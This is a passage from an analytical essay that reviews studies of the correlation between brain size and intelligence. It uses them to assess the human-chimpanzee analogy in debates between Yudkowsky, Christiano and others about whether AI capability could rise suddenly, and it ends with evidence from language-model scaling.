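Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, dealt with the problem by combining four tests. Participants completed patterns, matched symbols to digits, answered verbal and numerical questions, and connected numbers and letters in alternating order. Cox's team estimated the factor common to all four, which removes much of the noise specific to each test, and found that it correlated at 0.276 with brain volume. The estimate drew on 18,426 people with a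 scan and at least one test, about 8,000 of whom had complete data. The result is not independent of Nave's, because both teams used the UK Biobank. Cox's team did not adjust for height, which may account for a little of the gap between the two correlations, since Nave's rises from 0.19 to 0.21 without that adjustment.

Gignac and Bates (2017) make the strongest case for a higher figure in *Brain volume and intelligence*. They took 32 samples of healthy adults from Pietschnig's 2015 collection and graded the intelligence tests used in each. An "excellent" measure generally needed at least nine tests, covering three or more kinds of ability and lasting at least 40 minutes. Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, can take 45 minutes but rated only "fair" because it tests one kind of reasoning.

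Gignac and Bates also corrected for range restriction. University students, for instance, have a narrower spread of IQs than the whole population, and a narrow spread hides part of a correlation, much as height seems to matter less in basketball if one looks only at professionals. The correction is:

*r*_corrected = *u* × *r* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

Here *u* is the standard deviation of IQ in the population divided by its standard deviation in the sample. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.24 among students whose IQs have a standard deviation of 12, compared with 15 in the population. Then *u* is 1.25, and the corrected correlation is about 0.30.

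After this correction, the average correlation was 0.21 for fair tests, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones. Gignac and Bates concluded that the true value is about 0.40. Their reasoning about test quality is sound, but the 13 samples with excellent tests had only 565 people in total, an average of 43 each, and publication bias distorts small studies most. They checked the pattern of significant results and found that a real effect had probably produced it. This is good evidence that the correlation is above zero, but it does not rule out that 0.39 is too high.

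### The 2022 meta-analysis

Pietschnig and colleagues examined the question again in 2022, using 454 correlations from 194 independent samples and more than 26,000 people. They give the number of studies as 86 in the abstract, but in the methods section they describe 86 from the 2015 collection plus 57 new ones. Among healthy people the correlation was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.27. It rose to 0.29 when they corrected for range restriction in the samples that had the necessary data.

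Earlier meta-analyses had disagreed partly because researchers made different but defensible choices, so Pietschnig's team tried all the combinations it considered reasonable. The team selected the data in 27 ways, depending on whether to include children, patients and weaker tests. It then analysed each selection in 16 ways, varying how it corrected, transformed and averaged the correlations. The resulting 432 analyses gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, mostly in the 0.20s, and the most extreme values were also the least precise. The team also drew 100,000 random subsets of the healthy samples, half of which gave a correlation between 0.24 and 0.26.

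None of the 432 analyses reached the 0.40 that Gignac and Bates had proposed. Their approach gave 0.34 when applied to the larger collection. The 2022 data did confirm that test quality matters, since the uncorrected correlation was 0.31 for excellent tests and 0.19 for good ones. The two teams therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. A typical study finds a correlation of 0.24, and a careful measure of general intelligence in a fully representative sample might give around 0.3.

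Pietschnig and colleagues think even a correlation of 0.24 is probably too high. Newer studies in their collection found weaker links than older ones, and two methods of adjusting for missing results lowered the estimate to 0.20 or 0.21. But Cox's team, which registered its plans in advance, found 0.276 in a very large sample, so treating 0.24 as an upper limit seems too strict. Pietschnig's team also entered a correlation of zero for 30 results that the original researchers had described only as non-significant, which probably lowered its average slightly.

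### From correlations to IQ points

At a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has a predicted IQ 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15). The prediction is very loose, because among people with brains of the same size, IQ would still have a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

The table shows the same conversion for other estimates. Its last column gives the chance that, of two people chosen at random, the one with the larger brain also has the higher IQ, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

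| Estimate | *r* | Shared variance | IQ points per SD of brain size | Larger brain has higher IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 432 analyses | 0.10 | 1% | 1.5 | 53% |
| Nave and colleagues | 0.19 | 4% | 2.9 | 56% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | 0.24 | 6% | 3.6 | 58% |
| Cox and colleagues | 0.276 | 8% | 4.1 | 59% |
| Highest of the 432 analyses | 0.37 | 14% | 5.6 | 62% |
| Gignac and Bates | 0.40 | 16% | 6.0 | 63% |

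Pietschnig and colleagues themselves give a much smaller figure, writing that if two people differ by 10 IQ points, a correlation of 0.24 means that brain size explains only 0.9 points of the difference. But 0.9 is 6% of 15 points, not of 10, and it measures something different from the 3.6-point figure.

The figure of 0.9 points is calculated from a gap in IQ. Two people who differ by 15 IQ points have brains that differ in size, on average, by only 0.24 standard deviations. A brain difference of that size predicts an IQ difference of 0.24 × 0.24 × 15, or 0.9 points. For a 10-point gap, the result would be 0.6. The figure of 3.6 points is the IQ difference predicted by a full standard deviation in brain size, so it is the appropriate figure for predicting IQ from brain size.

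Nave and colleagues found that an extra 100 cc of brain predicted a test score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points, and about five more months of schooling. These figures apply to people with brains of ordinary size. The link looked weaker or disappeared at both extremes of brain volume, which is a reason not to extend the trend far beyond the normal range.

### Does a larger brain raise intelligence?

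People with larger brains might score higher on intelligence tests for reasons unrelated to brain size. A prosperous family may give its children better food, which helps their brains grow, and better schools, which raise their test scores. Comparing siblings removes this problem, because they grow up in the same family. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, such comparisons need few assumptions but have less statistical power, since siblings differ less from each other than unrelated people do.

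Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, compared 36 pairs of siblings and found essentially no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. They suggested that the direct biological link might be quite small, but perhaps still large enough to have driven the evolution of bigger brains. With 36 pairs, the margin of error for the correlation is about 0.33 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2.

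*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used far more data. Among 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that recruited twins and siblings, brain volume and intelligence correlated at 0.18 within families after correction for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the corresponding correlation for head circumference was 0.19. The earlier null result was therefore probably due to chance and low statistical power. The within-family correlations are somewhat lower than the corrected estimates for unrelated people, so family background may still explain part of the overall correlation.

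Sibling comparisons cannot rule out that an illness affected both brain growth and test scores in one sibling, or that mental activity itself changes the brain. To separate these possibilities, researchers have used genome-wide association studies, which search the DNA of many people for variants associated with a trait.

In a review of genetic research on intelligence, Lee and Morris (2025) explain that if larger brains raise intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ. But a variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, such as by improving the connections between neurons.

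Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, identified 24 leading genetic variants for brain volume in data from 47,316 people, then looked up each one in a separate study of intelligence with about 270,000 people. All 24 shifted IQ in the same direction as brain volume. If the directions were random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 17 million. But of the 243 leading variants for intelligence, only 151, or 62%, shifted brain volume in the same direction, compared with about 122 expected by chance.

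The result is good evidence that the two traits share biological causes, but the gap between 100% and 62% is harder to interpret. The study of brain volume was much smaller, so its estimates were noisier, and noise gives many weak effects the wrong sign. Some of the gap may reflect that difference in sample size.

Jansen and colleagues also used Mendelian randomization, which treats the random inheritance of genetic variants as a natural experiment. Their results indicated that brain volume affects intelligence and that intelligence affects brain volume almost as strongly. The method assumes that a variant influences the second trait only through the first, which is probably false for many variants. The 92 genes that Jansen's team linked to both traits are mainly involved in regulating cell growth, which could plausibly affect brain size and brain performance separately.

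Another Mendelian randomization study, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, found that genetic variants for a larger head in infancy were associated with higher test scores, while variants for birth weight and length were not. General growth before birth is therefore unlikely to explain the link.

Lee and Morris consider a causal link probable, but they note that the match with IQ became weaker when larger studies identified more genetic variants for brain size. They suggest that total volume may stand in for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. If so, extra volume would help only when it came with more neurons in those regions.

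### Why men do not outscore women

Comparing men and women shows that other features of the brain can offset its size. Cox and colleagues cite an average brain volume about 1.41 standard deviations larger in men than in women, with little or no difference in average intelligence. If size had the same effect between the sexes as it does within each, a correlation of 0.24 would predict a male advantage of 0.24 × 1.41 × 15, or about 5 IQ points. No such advantage exists, even though brain volume correlates with intelligence about equally strongly in men and women.

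Part of men's extra brain volume may serve their larger bodies, as van Schaik's team assumed when it derived a correction for primates. Nave and colleagues point out that women have a thicker cortex on average, which may also compensate for their smaller volume, although nobody has shown that it does.

Brain volume is only one of several features that correlate with intelligence. In 672 people aged about 73, Ritchie and colleagues found that total brain size accounted for about 12% of the variation in general ability. Adding measures of the brain's tissues, wiring and signs of ageing raised the figure to about 20%. Cox's team also combined several such measures, which accounted for 13.6% of the variation among participants over 63 but only 5.4% among younger participants.

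A correlation within one group therefore cannot by itself predict the difference in intelligence between two groups whose brains differ in more than size. This limit also applies to the 2026 estimate for Neanderthals.

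## What does this mean for the argument that scaling up AI brings sudden gains?

According to the scaling analogy, a roughly threefold larger brain made humans far more capable than chimpanzees, so a modest enlargement of an AI system might bring a similar jump. The weak link between brain size and IQ seems to count against only part of this argument, because its best-known defender, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, does not think size explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

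### Two versions of the argument

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI's effects to build up gradually. Much of the exchange, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), concerns what the human case proves. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the case. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

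1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The human brain is three or four times larger and somewhat rewired, but natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes.
2. Humans can master subjects such as nuclear physics, which played no part in their ancestors' survival. Chimpanzees cannot.
3. A modest change to a mind can therefore bring a very large gain in many subjects at once.
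4. AI developers constantly make modest changes to their systems, and nobody knows which of them would have this effect.
5. AI may therefore become much more capable suddenly, even if its size and design change gradually.

The supplement compares this to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each fission sets off, on average, slightly less than one further fission, and grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more.

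The third step can mean that size alone produced human intelligence, or that some small change did, whether in size, wiring or the ability to learn from others. Yudkowsky defends only the second claim. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he wrote that the fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees "tells us very little", because most of the differences between the two species are almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. He argued that if enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, since organs can change size quickly under strong selection.

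Christiano gives size more credit. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, he guessed that the difference was mainly one of brain size or neuron count, together with design changes like those already under way in other primates. Yet he expects AI to progress smoothly. Yudkowsky told Cotra that intelligence would be less frightening if hominins had simply added more brain and gained predictably more ability. So proof that brain size matters a great deal could support steady, predictable progress as well as it supports a sudden jump.

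The claim about small changes also need not depend on size. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and with far less computing power than it takes to train today's language models.

### What the fossils can and cannot test

Neanderthals are weak evidence against a link between brain size and intelligence, since there is little sign that they were much less able than modern humans. If the two species were equally able, their different fates must have had other causes, perhaps population size, culture or luck, and individual ability is a poor guide to a population's power.

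The analogy tends to confuse the ability of individual brains with what a whole species can achieve. The Moon landing took a species with billions of members, writing and universities, and no lone human could have managed it. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2013 that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so the gap between individual brains may be smaller than the Moon landing suggests. He also pointed out that people with essentially unchanged brains produced all the technological progress in known history.

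*H. floresiensis* apparently made stone tools with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, but we can't tell from the tools how capable it was in general. They are consistent with ability rising steadily with brain size, and also with ability jumping at some point between *H. floresiensis* and modern humans.

### Extrapolating from people to chimpanzees

Data from living people allow a rough test. A chimpanzee's brain is about 960 cc smaller than a human's, and the standard deviation among people is roughly 120 cc. Nave's correlation of 0.19 and gain of 0.14 standard deviations per 100 cc imply about 136 cc, while single-sex samples give figures nearer 100 cc. At 120 cc, the average chimpanzee's brain size is eight standard deviations below the average human's. If each standard deviation corresponds to 3.6 IQ points, the predicted gap is 29 points.

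That would give a chimpanzee an IQ of 71. Many people with an IQ of 71 can read, hold a job and explain their plans to others, and no chimpanzee does any of these things. Either brain size has a much larger effect between species than among people, or something besides size matters a great deal.

The calculation assumes that every extra cubic centimetre has the same effect. But 120 cc is 9% of a human brain and 31% of a chimpanzee's. If equal percentage increases have equal effects, the chimpanzee is about 14 standard deviations away instead of eight. The table shows how much the result changes with this assumption and with the correlation.

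| Correlation | Predicted gap, equal effect per cc | Predicted gap, equal effect per percentage increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (siblings, corrected for measurement error) | 22 points | 38 points |
| 0.24 (typical study) | 29 points | 50 points |
| 0.30 (careful test, representative sample) | 36 points | 63 points |
| 0.40 (Gignac and Bates) | 48 points | 84 points |

Christiano made a similar extrapolation in the discussion with Cotra and got about four standard deviations, which he described as comparing a chimpanzee to "an IQ 40 human". With the straight-line method and a standard deviation of 120 cc, that result requires a correlation of 0.5, higher than any of the recent estimates. A correlation of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 100 cc come closer to his result, at 3.8. Christiano had expected chimpanzees to fall far below the extrapolated line. He thought they did not, so he took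 brain size more seriously as an explanation.

Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair. He said that people with an IQ of 40 often have damaged brains, and that a damaged large brain differs from a healthy small one. Christiano replied that he was only pointing to the size of the predicted gap, which would be completely debilitating in a person. They also disagreed about how able chimpanzees are, which is hard to settle because IQ scores rank people against other people and have no agreed meaning for an ape.

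The wide range of answers also shows why a weak correlation among people does not rule out a large effect between species. A correlation depends on how much brain size varies as well as on how strongly it affects intelligence. Brain size varies little among people, so differences in genes, health, schooling and luck on the day of the test outweigh its effect. If brain sizes varied four times as widely, while the effect of each cubic centimetre and all the other influences stayed the same, the correlation would rise from 0.24 to about 0.70.

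The same data rule out some strong claims about size. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that a 25% larger brain cannot automatically make someone superintelligent, because some living people already have brains that large. But, as with Neanderthals, we cannot tell from correlations among living people what extra volume would add to a brain wired differently.

### How wide is the human range?

Defenders of the analogy often add that all humans are close together on any scale that includes other animals. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's version, in which the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured by number of neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution required. An AI that improved steadily on such a scale would pass very quickly from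 below the average person to beyond Einstein.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) tests this idea with chess. Elo ratings predict how often one chess player will beat another. A beginner might be rated 300 and a novice 800. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for a perfect player. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

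In chess, the room for improvement above the best humans looks small partly because the rules limit how well anyone can play, however intelligent they are. Science and engineering have no such obvious limit. But chess does show that people with brains of much the same size can differ enormously in a skill, mostly because of practice and talent. Small differences in anatomy therefore don't guarantee small differences in performance, and AI could progress through the human range slowly on some tasks and quickly on others.

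### Bigger brains or better wiring?

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument for better wiring is based on the energy that brains use. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would shrink the brain and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. If so, size and wiring increased each other's effects, and no single percentage of the gain in intelligence can be attributed to size.

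Brains could also have grown because thinking became more useful for other reasons, such as a new diet or larger social groups. Christiano favours this kind of explanation. He notes that brain size has also increased rapidly in other primates and in birds, which suggests that whatever started the growth is much older than the split between humans and chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky objected that if size were enough, elephants and large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a big animal can feed a big brain more easily. In a follow-up discussion, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had studied brain evolution, cited findings that brain mass rises with roughly the 1.6 power of the number of neurons in rodents, but with only the 1.1 power in primates. Ten times as many neurons would require a brain about 40 times as heavy in a rodent and about 13 times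 as heavy in a primate. Packing neurons more densely changes the brain's hardware, but measuring brain volume doesn't detect it.

Shulman also suggested that intelligence is less useful in some ways of life. He said that among people, IQ correlates with job performance at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but closer to 0.2 for simple manual work. For an elephant, which has no hands, the figure might be 0.1 or 0.05, so selection for intelligence would be weaker. The animal figures are guesses, and Shulman said that his explanations were still not fully satisfying.

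Yudkowsky moderated his claim when Cotra questioned him. He did not insist that there was a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. He expected that most of what set hominins apart from dinosaurs, perhaps 95%, already existed in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Cotra then asked why the matching breakthrough in AI should still be ahead, when it could already have happened with the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because a key innovation that took millions of years to show its full effects is a poor precedent for a sudden jump.

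### What evolution selected for

Christiano's main reply to the analogy is that evolution and AI developers select for different things. Evolution favours animals that survive and reproduce, and being able to do science did little for an ape's survival. Chimpanzees are useless as engineers because they were never selected for engineering. Once selection began to favour the relevant abilities in hominins, those abilities could rise quickly without any sharp threshold. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they should find the intermediate steps that evolution skipped.

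Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for engineering either. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could later build nuclear plants. He argued that such general ability must therefore be possible, and must be reachable from a chimpanzee-like brain through a fairly small number of genetic changes.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* partly agrees with Yudkowsky. Evolution moves in small steps, so a rapid rise in ability suggests that small changes to some kinds of mind bring large gains, and AI developers could also come across such changes. The essay calls this only weak evidence. It adds that developers optimise for test scores and other stand-ins for intelligence, so they may miss some of the intermediate steps that Christiano expects them to find. A commenter defended Christiano by arguing that evolution may have begun to favour general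 intelligence only recently, in which case the rise could have been continuous but fast.

Christiano's explanation shows that the human case is compatible with smooth progress in AI, but not that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky complained that it explained away one curve without offering a measured one to replace it.

### Culture as the missing factor

Vinding explains the gap differently. Humans gained symbolic language and technology that each generation could improve, and Vinding calls both "zero-to-one" steps. A species can go from no science to some science only once. Most of this change happened between early humans and people today, and their brains are much alike, so Vinding attributes it to networks of brains rather than single brains.

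Quintin Pope has made a related argument about speed. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves part of what people learn. As a rough calculation, a brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, or one generation of natural selection. If culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of that learning, it would still pass on more than 100,000 updates per generation.

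*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that Pope's account is misleading about evolutionary history. Other animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to crack nuts by watching their elders. Humans may therefore owe more to better copying than to a completely new ability. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it lasts for about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95% it lasts for about 20, and at 99% for about 100.

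This arithmetic supports the claim that a small change can have large effects, but it also gives a reason why the same change might do little for AI. Language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing from the start, so they already have much of the benefit that culture gave humans. The book's online supplement acknowledges that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI, and suggests other candidates, such as better long-term memory or AI systems that build smarter ones. These need their own evidence, because the history of the human brain contains no example of either.

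### Measuring AI directly

Size, wiring, diet and social life all changed together as brains evolved, and only one species came to build computers. AI developers can change one thing at a time and measure the result. They have also covered a much wider range of sizes. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The supplement cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. By that estimate, the models grew 1,200-fold in four years, which is more than six threefold enlargements in a row. They improved greatly, but they did not go through six changes as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. Developers also increased training data and computing power, so size explains only part of the improvement.

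In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows. By their formula, tripling the number of parameters lowers the error by about 8%, provided the model has enough data and training. Shulman relied on such scaling laws in the 2021 discussion. Yudkowsky replied that the curves could stay smooth while their practical meaning changed, so a model might do as well on tests as predicted without seeming much smarter in conversation. Shulman answered that people's impressions of how much sense a model makes had followed the test scores closely. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3's success fitted the scaling view better than his own.

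Parameter counts are a poor way to compare models with different designs. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, so a total in the trillions can exaggerate the computation behind an answer. Better design can also substitute for size. Christiano estimated in 2021 that an improved version of the LSTM, an older type of network, was only about threefold behind the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If that is right, switching from the improved LSTM to the transformer helped about as much as making a model three times larger.

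Smaller models have since matched or outscored much larger ones. Google's PaLM, released in 2022 with 540 billion parameters, scored about 69% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini reached about the same score in 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many, after training on roughly four times as much text. Some of that text came from larger AI models, and so did part of Phi-3-mini's ability. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 37% of the problems on a mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 87%.

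Like the evidence from brains, these results show that size helps but does not determine ability. They also show that a change in training can greatly improve a particular skill without any increase in size, which is closer to Yudkowsky's claim than to the simple version of the analogy. We cannot yet tell from the measurements whether such a gain could arrive suddenly in nearly every skill at once. Shulman noted in 2021 that scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him confident about the next two but not the next ten.
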